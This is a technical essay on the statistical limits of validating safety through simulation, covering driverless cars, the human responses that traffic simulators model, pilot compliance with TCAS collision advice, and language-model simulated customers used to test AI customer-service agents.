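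No valid method can give a tighter bound from the same data without a further assumption. If δ were just below 3/n, n pairs would still show no discrepancy slightly more than 5% of the time, so a method with 95% confidence cannot rule out that value of δ.

In this case, the simulation adds nothing to the bound, because a thousand real runs without a failure already show, by the rule of three, that the real failure probability is below 0.3%. The simulator helps when failures are common enough to appear in the paired tests. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of a very large number of simulated runs, and 1,000 paired tests include ten real failures, all of which the simulator predicted. The bound is then 1.3%, compared with 1.7% from the real tests alone.

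A good simulator would reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate a rare failure probability, but the number would still be too large. Suppose the real probability is 10⁻⁶, and the simulator produces failures equally often and predicts 90% of the real ones, so the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.9. The number of real tests needed for a relative error of 10% then falls from 100 million to 19 million. To reach that error with 1,000 real tests, each paired with a simulation, the simulator could miss only about one real failure in 200,000, and confirming that it was this accurate would require observing a great many real failures.

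*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proves a related bound that uses the distance between real and simulated paths. Suppose a car stays at least 3 metres from a stationary obstacle in all but one simulated run in a million, and its real path stays within 1 metre of the simulated one in all but one run in 1,000. The real car then stays at least 2 metres from the obstacle in all but about one run in 1,000. As before, the bound adds the two probabilities, but it also subtracts the 1-metre difference between the paths from the 3-metre distance.

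Qin and colleagues find the limit on path differences by sorting the differences from paired runs and choosing one near the top of the list. In a test with a simple model of a car, 50 pairs were enough for a limit meant to hold 95% of the time, and using 3,000 pairs lowered it by only about 9%. But a limit that holds in all but one run in a million requires at least 999,999 pairs, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite limit.

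### Concentrating real tests on dangerous scenarios

Engineers could use the simulator to choose real tests where a discrepancy seems most likely. Suppose the car comes dangerously close to another road user in one in 1,000 simulated scenarios, and discrepancies happen only in these close scenarios. If 3,000 paired tests of randomly chosen close scenarios show no discrepancy, the discrepancy rate in close scenarios is at most 0.001. Multiplying by the frequency of close scenarios bounds δ at 10⁻⁶, using 3,000 tests instead of the 3 million needed when sampling from all scenarios.

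The saving comes from assuming that the other 99.9% of scenarios contain no discrepancies. Without that assumption, showing that their discrepancy rate is below 10⁻⁶ would take another 3 million tests. The assumption is risky because a scenario can look safe in simulation when the simulator leaves out what makes it dangerous in reality. In one test at GoMentum Station, the simulated car kept well clear of the pedestrian dummy, but the real car came dangerously close.

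A weaker assumption is that discrepancies are rarer, but still possible, in scenarios that look safe. Engineers could then run most real tests on close scenarios and some on the rest, weighting the results as in importance sampling. Luo and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind for future work, and Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real tests where the gap between simulation and reality is larger. Weighting would make the estimate more precise if the engineers were right about where discrepancies occur. A bound that holds even if they are wrong depends mainly on the tests in scenarios that look safe.

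The calculation also uses the simulator's figure of one close scenario in 1,000. If such scenarios are ten times as common on real roads, the bound is ten times too low.

### Near misses and extreme value theory

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a test fleet can measure how often they occur. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to design flood defences, offers a way to extrapolate from them to collisions. It shows that, for many probability distributions, the amounts by which measurements exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves. Suppose a near miss is an encounter in which the car comes within 1 metre of another vehicle, and let x be the distance by which it crosses that limit. A gap of 0.8 metres gives x = 0.2, and a collision occurs at x = 1. The share of near misses that go at least as far as x is then approximately

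(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the typical size of x and ξ describes the tail. A positive ξ means that extreme values are relatively common, and a negative ξ means that x has a maximum. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

The table shows how strongly the result depends on ξ when one encounter in 1,000 is a near miss and σ is 0.1 metres.

| ξ | Share of near misses that become collisions | Collisions per encounter |
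|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A fleet would record about 100 near misses in 100,000 encounters, enough to estimate ξ only to within about 0.2 at 95% confidence, so the data would be consistent with all three rows. Even so, the highest of the three collision rates is about a seventh of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the upper bound that the rule of three would give for 100,000 encounters without a collision.

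The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, because a slightly longer delay would turn a near miss into a crash. But a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake for them, and may hit them without ever having had a similar near miss. A hundred near misses caused by late braking would fit the curve well but provide no information about undetected pedestrians.

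Simulation can help estimate the near-miss rate, but near misses may be harder to predict than average behaviour. Luo and colleagues compared a simulation in which other vehicles followed fixed paths with a more computationally demanding one in which they reacted. The correlation between the two simulations was about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at an intersection. With that correlation, control variates can reduce the variance by at most 18%, unless a trained model improves the prediction.

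### Physical limits on the simulator's error

If engineers could prove a limit on how far a real car strays from its simulated path, the discrepancy rate would be zero for every simulated run that avoided a collision by more than that distance, and they wouldn't need millions of paired tests. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes a condition of this kind called reachset conformance, which requires the model's range of possible outcomes to contain everything the real system can do, at every moment and in every test case. Under this condition, the real system can't collide if none of the model's possible outcomes is a collision.

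It is hard to find a limit that is both certain and small enough to be useful. Suppose friction prevents a car from accelerating or braking at more than 8 m/s². If a real car and a simulated one start at the same position and speed, their accelerations can differ by at most 16 m/s², so after t seconds they can be up to 8t² metres apart. This allows a gap of 8 metres after one second and 32 after two, which is far too much for ordinary traffic. If the accelerations never differ by more than 0.5 m/s², the cars stay within 0.25 metres of each other for one second and within 4 metres for four. This smaller limit is useful for short manoeuvres, but it depends on the simulator's accuracy and doesn't follow from friction alone.

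Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure a limit on the model's error using real robots. They command the robot from N randomly chosen states, compare each movement with the model's prediction, and use the largest error as the limit. With confidence 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ, the error in a new random movement will stay within this limit with probability at least 1 − e. At 95% confidence, e is about 3/N, as in the rule of three. They add errors up to the limit to their simulations and design controllers that work despite them. These controllers worked without further tuning on a four-legged robot and a group of small wheeled robots.

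For rare failures, measuring the error of short movements saves no testing time if the bound for a whole run is the sum of the bounds for its steps. Akella and colleagues describe a model that updates ten times a second, so a ten-second run has 100 steps. Showing that the chance of any step in a run exceeding the error limit is below 10⁻⁶ would require about 300 million sampled steps, which would take about 8,300 hours, the same as 3 million complete runs. The sampled states would also have to occur as often as they do in real operation.

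Sangeerth and colleagues avoid some of this sampling by assuming continuity, which can fail when objects touch. Limits on motion also leave out many sensing errors. If a simulated car detects a pedestrian and brakes while the real one detects nothing and continues, their accelerations can differ by 8 m/s², so a limit of 0.5 m/s² doesn't apply. The bound on the real failure probability then has to include the chance of such an error, which is part of P(not A) in the earlier calculation and must be estimated from measurements.

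## Simulating people who react to the machine

A road surface has the same grip whichever policy drives the car, but other people's behaviour depends partly on what the car does. A simulator therefore needs a model of how people react, and a model that is accurate for one policy may be wrong for another.

### Why a new policy can invalidate a simulator

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a software update that replaces one policy, π, with another, π′. A simulator that is accurate for π misses a crash risk of 10⁻⁸ in π′, because π′ makes an odd manoeuvre that π never made. They claim that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy, and in a footnote they call it even harder than creating a safe driverless car. That would follow only if engineers had no easier way to learn how people react to π′ than to drive with it for billions of hours.

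A rare manoeuvre may need less testing if engineers stage it deliberately. Suppose π′ makes the manoeuvre once in 100 million hours, and engineers stage it 300 times with human drivers without a crash. By the rule of three, at most 1% of these manoeuvres lead to a crash, with 95% confidence, so they add no more than 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per hour. If the manoeuvre always caused a crash, as in the example, the first trial would reveal it.

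Engineers would first have to find the manoeuvre. They could run π′ in the simulator and look for actions that no earlier recording contains. This could work even if the simulated people are unrealistic, because the simulator runs the car's real software. For a 95% chance of seeing the manoeuvre at least once, they would need about 300 million simulated hours, which would take a little over a year on 1,000 processors at the speed of O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator. The search would fail if the car made the manoeuvre only in response to something that simulated people never do.

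The claim is much more convincing for common interactions. Suppose the car merges in front of another vehicle once an hour. To miss fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per hour, the simulator could miss at most one crash in 10 billion merges. Confirming this directly would take 30 billion merges, which is as hard as testing the policy itself. However, the result would also apply to other policies that merge in the same way.

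A general bound covers both cases. For each situation x, let d(x) be the largest difference between the probabilities that real and simulated people will respond in any given way. Let D(π) be the average total of d(x) over all the situations that a car with policy π meets in an hour. The simulator's error for π is at most D(π). If no situation is more than C times as common under π′ as under π, the error for π′ is at most

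D(π′) ≤ C × D(π).

If π makes a manoeuvre once in a billion hours and π′ makes it once in 100 million, C is at least 10. If π never makes it, C is infinite and there is no bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this case. To use the bound, engineers must also compare people's responses and not only accident rates, because a simulator whose drivers are too careless at junctions and too careful on motorways could give the right accident rate for π by coincidence.

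The argument would be much weaker if human responses generalised across policies. If drivers react only to another car's position, speed and signals, recordings of ordinary traffic already contain their reactions to many clumsy and aggressive manoeuvres. Those recordings are less useful if drivers treat a car differently when they can tell it is driverless.

### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to simulate other road users is log replay, in which they repeat the movements that a sensor-equipped car once recorded. This is realistic as long as the tested car drives exactly as the recording car did. If it brakes slightly earlier, the car behind still follows its recorded path and can run into it.

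In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) at Lyft's self-driving division compared log replay with reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the tested car. They trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. The network receives a bird's-eye view of the area around one road user and predicts that road user's next steering angle and speed. The simulator runs the network for every road user, moves them all a short distance and repeats, so each can respond to what the others just did.

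They used both kinds of traffic to test a planner, another neural network trained to imitate human driving. The table shows how many errors of each kind they counted. Passiveness means the car fails to move when it should.

| Error | Log replay | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were false alarms, in which the planner drove slightly slower than the original car and the recorded car behind didn't adjust. In others, the planner was at fault because it failed to start at a green light. With reactive agents, the car behind stopped in both cases, and the failure to start counted as passiveness instead of a collision. A developer who ignored rear collisions in log replay would have missed this fault.

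But passiveness rose by 92, more than the number of rear collisions that disappeared. Bergamini and colleagues examined the scenes and found that the planner stayed stopped at junctions while the cars around it were stationary. Cars at a green light usually move off at about the same time, so the planner could imitate the recordings by responding to nearby cars rather than the light. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. It did not show up in log replay because the recorded cars always moved off on time.

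The reactive agents had also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that they made the same mistake, so simulated cars at a junction could all wait for each other. On a real road, human drivers would usually move off and the planner might follow them, so the count of 124 may be too high an estimate of how often the planner would get stuck.

### Rules for simulated drivers

Engineers can also write rules for the other drivers. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

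acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s* is the preferred gap, s₀ is the gap to keep when stationary, T is the preferred time gap, and a and b are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 15 m/s, with v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds and a = 1.5 m/s². Behind a car at the same speed, the preferred gap is 24.5 metres, and if the actual gap is 30 metres, the driver barely accelerates. If the tested car cuts in 12 metres ahead, the driver instantly brakes at 5.2 m/s².

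The rule reacts better than real drivers, who take time to respond and may not be looking, but it also ignores any car that isn't directly ahead. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, describe a junction where an IDM car kept to the centre of its lane and drove into the tested car's path, while a learned agent adjusted its turn to make room. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that such rules capture important overall traffic patterns but do not reproduce the differences between individual drivers well.

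Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan, a widely used test for driving software, with cars controlled by a diffusion model. This neural network gradually turns random noise into plausible movements. For efficiency, only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car react to it, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenarios. Each score combines collisions, comfort, progress and other measures.

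| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned adjustments) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The rule-based planners came first in IDM traffic and last of these four in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that their learned traffic is fairer, because the rule-based planners had benefited from simplified traffic. This is plausible, since PDM-Closed uses IDM. But Diffusion-Planner may have gained a similar advantage in the learned traffic, because both are similar kinds of neural network. No road test shows which ranking is right. The choice of traffic mattered less on a random selection of scenarios, where PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion-Planner in both kinds of traffic.

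The first row of the table reverses log replay, with the tested car following a recorded path while the other cars react. The path, which a human had driven, scored only 68.8 because the IDM cars moved differently from the original traffic and the tested car could not respond to them.

### How researchers score realism

Peng and colleagues measured realism by comparing simulated traffic with recordings. In one comparison, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and recorded distributions of times to collision. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.015 for the learned agents and 0.062 for IDM. The learned agents' movements were also nearly as varied as those in the recordings, with a diversity score of 0.987 compared with 0.988 for the recordings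 and 0.841 for IDM.

Small differences between collision rates are hard to interpret on this test. The recorded vehicles had a collision rate of 0.40% with each other in eight-second scenes. Real cars crash far less often, so errors in the recorded positions or sizes probably caused most of these collisions. The learned agents had a rate of 0.44%, which is close to the rate in the recordings but is almost no evidence about real crashes.

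Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Rahmani and colleagues list among the field's major benchmarks, produce 32 simulations of the eight seconds after each recorded moment. A model scores well if its simulations give a high probability to what really happened, as measured by quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. A model that always predicts the same future scores badly whenever people do something else, so the scoring rewards variety.

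*SimNet* measured separately how well simulated drivers match recordings and how well they react to the tested car. When the tested car followed its recorded path, log replay had no position error, while the learned agents were about 3 metres off on average after five seconds. In another test, Bergamini and colleagues put a stationary car in front of a moving one. The replayed car hit it every time, while the learned agents avoided it in 97% of scenes. The learned agents did much better, but a simulated driver that hits a stationary car in 3% of scenes can't be used to estimate a crash rate of one in a million.

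Even a perfect match with recorded traffic would not show how people respond to a new action. A score based on recordings averages over people's responses to recorded actions. If no recorded car reversed out of a junction, two models could have the same score while one predicts that following drivers will stop and the other predicts a crash. More recordings of the same kind would not help choose between them.

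Recordings can also leave the cause of a common action unclear. Suppose that, at 999 of 1,000 green lights, a driver moves off at the same time as the neighbouring cars. A model that bases its predictions on the light and one that bases them on the neighbouring cars make the same prediction in those 999 cases, so their scores are almost equal. If the tested car hesitates at a green light, the first model predicts that other drivers will go ahead, and the second predicts that they will wait. Rahmani and colleagues call the missing property "counterfactual validity under intervention", meaning that a model still gives the right responses when someone changes what the car does.

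Engineers could get the missing evidence by randomly varying how quickly a test car moves off from traffic lights, within safe limits, and recording what the drivers behind it do. Because the car's delay is random, any consistent difference in how those drivers behave after short and long delays must be a response to the delay.

### A model of how drivers avoid collisions

A cognitive model predicts behaviour from what people can see, what they expect and how quickly they can decide, which might help it to generalise to situations that recordings don't contain. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, developed one at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise, including the unpleasant surprise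 of failing to get what they want. The simulated driver works as follows:

- It sees how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. It can't detect very slow growth, so it is late to notice a distant car braking.
- It imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take, and gives more weight to those that obey traffic rules.
- While its current plan looks likely to end badly, surprise builds up. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.
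- It considers a limited number of plans and chooses one that best balances avoiding a collision with staying in lane, keeping up speed and not braking or steering harshly. Moving its foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulated run at 15 m/s, with the car ahead 1.5 seconds away, the driver took 0.6 seconds to notice braking, 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move its foot, or 1.4 seconds in total.

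Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. The data for the second came from a driving simulator in Leeds, where 21 or 22 people faced each of three versions of the conflict. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans cut its crash rate to 51.6%.

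They then tested the model, without further adjustment, on data from a driving simulator in Canada, where a car turned right into the participant's lane without giving way. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the participants, the model avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill but often crashed when that car never stopped. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, or without uncertainty about the other car's path, it avoided every crash even when the other car never stopped. A simulator that used such ideal drivers would miss crashes that real drivers have.

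The model's success in a new situation is some evidence that human responses generalise, which a reply to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would need to show. But in all these experiments the other vehicle behaved like a careless human driver rather than a machine that drives in unfamiliar ways. The model also assumes that the other vehicle will not react, so two simulated drivers at a narrow gap could not work out who should go first. Schumann and colleagues list this as a limitation.

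The model also differs from people in leaving out distraction, which could matter for rare crashes. About 10% of the Canadian participants in the harder version crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted. The model's response times also vary less than people's, since every simulated driver has the same settings. ADAPT, a leading learned model, did not match human behaviour well when the researchers tested it on the oncoming-car conflict, probably in part because its training data contained few emergencies.

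Waymo (2026) calls the model its Reference Driver and uses it mainly as a standard for its own cars, to judge whether a careful and competent human would have avoided the same crash. This is different from predicting how people around the car will behave. How hard the standard is to meet depends on which drivers the model imitates. With the published settings, the Reference Driver crashes in four out of five runs of the medium-angle conflict, so a car that crashed that often would match it.

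### Pilots who ignore collision warnings

Aviation has much more data on how people respond to a machine. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft carry, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Bak and Tran's proofs about collision-avoidance networks assumed that aircraft follow such advice instantly. According to *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018), TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. For later changes to the advice, *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* gives an assumed delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.25 g, or 0.35 g in urgent cases.

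Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before it passes closest to another aircraft. A pilot who responds as TCAS assumes will gain about 460 feet. One who takes 10 seconds to respond will gain about 335 feet, and one who ignores the instruction will gain nothing.

In recorded data, pilots often did not respond as assumed. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which pilots followed 41% of instructions to climb and 59% of instructions to descend, and a European study that found 59% for the two combined. Their own definition of following an instruction is generous, requiring a vertical speed of only 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

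Measured compliance also depends on how researchers classify pilots' responses. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed radar recordings from core European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, and found that pilots often did not follow the advice correctly. They judged the same flights by two methods. As summarised in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, pilots were following the advice after eight seconds in 38% of cases by one method and 55% by the other. The share who did the opposite was 34% or 1%, depending on the method.

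To see how much this could affect a risk estimate, suppose that following the advice cuts the chance of a collision to a tenth, ignoring the advice leaves that chance unchanged, and doing the opposite doubles it. The table combines these invented effects with the recorded response rates, and counts every response that was neither correct nor opposite as ignoring the advice.

| Assumed pilot response | Collision risk relative to having no TCAS |
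|---|---|
| Everyone follows the advice | 0.10 |
| 59% follow, the rest ignore it | 0.47 |
| 41% follow, the rest ignore it | 0.63 |
| European data, 55% follow and 1% do the opposite | 0.52 |
| European data, 38% follow and 34% do the opposite | 1.00 |

Under these assumptions, TCAS either halves the risk or has no effect, depending only on how analysts read the radar data. Real collision risk is probably less sensitive than this, because many of the recorded encounters were harmless. Londner and Moss cite a finding that 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Pilots may also ignore the advice if they can see the other aircraft and are certain they will stay clear of it.

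Safety studies can at least test several assumptions about how people respond. In 2009, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran 500,000 simulated encounters under several combinations of pilot responses to evaluate version 7.1 of TCAS. One purpose of this version was to correct advice that had confused some pilots into doing the opposite of what the advice meant. Because the designers had changed the advice to change how pilots responded, data on responses to the old advice could not simply be applied to the new version.

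A simulation that uses the right average response rate can still underestimate the risk if pilots respond less often in the more dangerous encounters. Suppose half of all encounters have a 1% chance of collision without TCAS, and pilots follow its advice in 90% of them. The other half have a 10% chance, and pilots follow the advice in only 30%. If following the advice removes 90% of the risk, the average chance of a collision is 3.7%. A simulation that applied the overall response rate of 60% to every encounter would give 2.5%, about a third too low.

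Londner and Moss used radar data to predict pilots' responses from features such as altitude, vertical speed and the type of advice. In simulations of dangerous encounters, a model with the same response rate everywhere underestimated the collision risk compared with one whose rate depended on the encounter. A traffic simulator could also underestimate risk if it had the right average share of inattentive drivers but spread them evenly over all situations.

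One remedy is to remove the human response. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* describes linking TCAS to the autopilot, a feature Airbus has developed and certified. The aircraft then responds in the way TCAS was designed for, provided that the crew leave the autopilot in control. Road users outside a driverless car have no such autopilot, so designers can't remove their responses from the calculation.

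### The limits of experiments with people

The 300 staged trials of an odd manoeuvre would be hard to carry out because researchers can't deliberately expose people to a serious risk of injury, and passers-by on a public road haven't agreed to take part. At GoMentum Station, Fremont and colleagues used a dummy as the pedestrian, which made a collision harmless, but the dummy couldn't react to the car. In a driving simulator, people can react and crash without being hurt. But they know they can't be hurt, so there is a second sim-to-real gap, between how people behave in the simulator and how they behave on the road.

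People who have consented to a safety experiment may expect something to happen, and that expectation grows once something has. In the Canadian study, each of the 52 participants faced three conflicts, and their response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition. Schumann and colleagues therefore used only each person's first response, which left 26 responses for each version of the conflict.

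Such samples can show how most people respond but not how often someone responds disastrously. If all 26 people had avoided a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would have been 11%. Showing that fewer than one driver in 1,000 would crash takes about 3,000 first responses without a crash, each from a different participant. This precision is unnecessary for a manoeuvre that happens once in 100 million hours, but common manoeuvres need far greater precision.

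Pilots in experiments also seem to follow advice more often than pilots in service. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs and were in compliance for an average of 96.6% of the time the advice lasted. The radar studies used different definitions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic responses raised the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance when the advice was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

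### How people adapt

The changes that spoiled the repeated trials in Canada would also happen on real roads, over months or years. Someone who meets a driverless taxi every day learns how early it brakes and whether it yields when it has right of way. A simulator based on first encounters would therefore be less accurate in the taxi's third year in a city than in its first week.

When people adapt to the car, the failure probability can rise without any change to the car itself. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car fails to stop in time in one of every 1,000 such cases. The chance of a collision is then 10⁻⁷ per encounter. If pedestrians learn that the car almost always stops and begin to step out ten times as often, the chance rises to 10⁻⁶. In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball used a game-theory model to predict that pedestrians would take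 advantage of cautious driverless cars in this way. His argument was theoretical, and people might also adapt in ways that reduce the risk, such as leaving more room behind a car that brakes early.

In either case, the base distribution P₀ depends on the policy and on how long people have been exposed to it. Importance sampling doesn't correct for this, because its weights restore the frequencies engineers assumed at the start. A software update can change P₀ again, since people used to the old version may misjudge the new one until they adapt.

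Pilots who repeatedly receive TCAS advice when they are already safely separated from other aircraft may come to trust it less. If so, a more sensitive version of TCAS would give earlier warnings, but fewer pilots would follow them. A simulation with a fixed response rate would include the benefit of earlier warnings but not the drop in compliance.

Engineers can't record how people will behave after three years with a car that hasn't been released. They can repeat the simulation under a range of assumptions, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory did for pilots. For example, simulated pedestrians could step out twice or ten times as often, and drivers could follow more closely or cut in more. The highest failure probability from these runs is an upper bound only if real behaviour stays within the range the engineers tried.

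## Software agents tested with simulated users

A software agent that changes flight bookings or arranges refunds reads a customer's messages, looks up records in a company's database and calls other programs, for example to cancel a ticket. Engineers can test it without simulating any physics, and they can copy the database and programs exactly, so most of the gap between the test and real use comes from the simulated customer.

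The equations of motion limit where another car can be a second from now, but nothing comparable limits what a customer types next. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages. Engineers can still prove some things about the agent's tools. For example, if the refund program rejects every payment above $100, no conversation can produce a larger one, though the agent could still refund the wrong order.

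To find out how often a software agent fails, engineers need a model of the customer, which they can build only from data on how people write. They usually use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the customer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent a database and company rules to follow. A program then checks whether the database ends in the expected state.

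The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers: 18 commercial models, nine open ones and four that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

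The agent failed in 36.4% of tasks with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and in 22.2% of tasks with the easiest. It failed more often with the four specially trained models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

The simulated customers were easier to serve because they were more cooperative and volunteered more information. The table compares GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with people.

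| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, one person answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The human customer bluntly repeated that the booking was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

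These failure rates use the automatic check, and customers often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the automatic failures to be successes, and 33% of the automatic successes to be failures or only partial successes. At most about 11% of the conversations failed by both the automatic check and the customers' judgment, so most conversations that failed by one did not fail by the other.

### The User-Sim Index

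Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each kind of behaviour, let M be its frequency in the simulator's messages and H its frequency in people's. The agreement between them is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H),

which is 100 when the frequencies are equal. For GPT-4o's politeness, it is 200 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. For its very short messages, it is only 6.7. Averaging such figures gives four scores: D₁ for style, D₂ for how much information the customer gives and when, D₃ for clarification, and D₄ for reactions to errors.

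Two more scores concern the agent's performance. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level. The average difference, weighted by the number of tasks, is the calibration error E. The last score, R, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey. The index is the average of all six:

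USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − E) + R]/6.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a realistic target for a simulator because people differ too.

A simulator can have a high index and still give an inaccurate failure rate, because E, which matters most for estimating that rate, makes up only a sixth of the index.

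| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error E |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared between groups | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 0.086 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest index in the table, but the agent's success rates with it matched those with people as closely as the rates with different groups of people matched each other. This could be partly luck, since the study included 31 simulators. Even so, a developer who chose the simulator with the highest index would have had a calibration error almost 50% larger than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

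The index also compares averages over all customers, so a simulator in which every customer is polite in 15% of messages gets the same politeness score as one in which 15% of customers are always polite. If one customer in 1,000 behaves in a way that causes a serious failure, leaving such customers out of the simulation hardly changes the index.

Zhou and colleagues list further limits. Their programs detect behaviour by matching words, and D₄ counts signs of frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. The participants were playing a role, with no real money or travel plans at stake, and all talked to the same agent. Replacing that agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the ranking of five simulators. But no people talked to the new agent, so the simulators could be less accurate for it, as simulated drivers can be for a new driving policy. *The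 Illusion of Intervention* adds that changing what a simulated user responds to can also change the kind of person the language model plays, so two agents may face different kinds of simulated customers.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less realistic overall, with the index falling from 70.9 to 64.6 and E rising from 0.18 to 0.29. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. *RealUserSim* (2026) also finds that models exaggerate handwritten instructions about behaviour. It instead gives the simulator one of 7,275 profiles drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

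### Other comparisons with people

A simulated success rate can be nearly right overall but far off for particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five simulated runs, with three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with American participants. But the rate with participants was 30.8% on the tasks with no simulated successes, and only 39.0% on those with three successes in five.

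The first difference arises partly from how the researchers selected the tasks. If all success probabilities were equally common, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average success probability of 14%, so more runs with the same simulator would also have produced some successes. The selection of tasks can't explain the second difference, because the same calculation gives 57% for tasks with three successes.

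Changing only the simulator, the model that played the customer, also affected the success rate, which went from 67.0% to 75.9% across all 115 shopping tasks.

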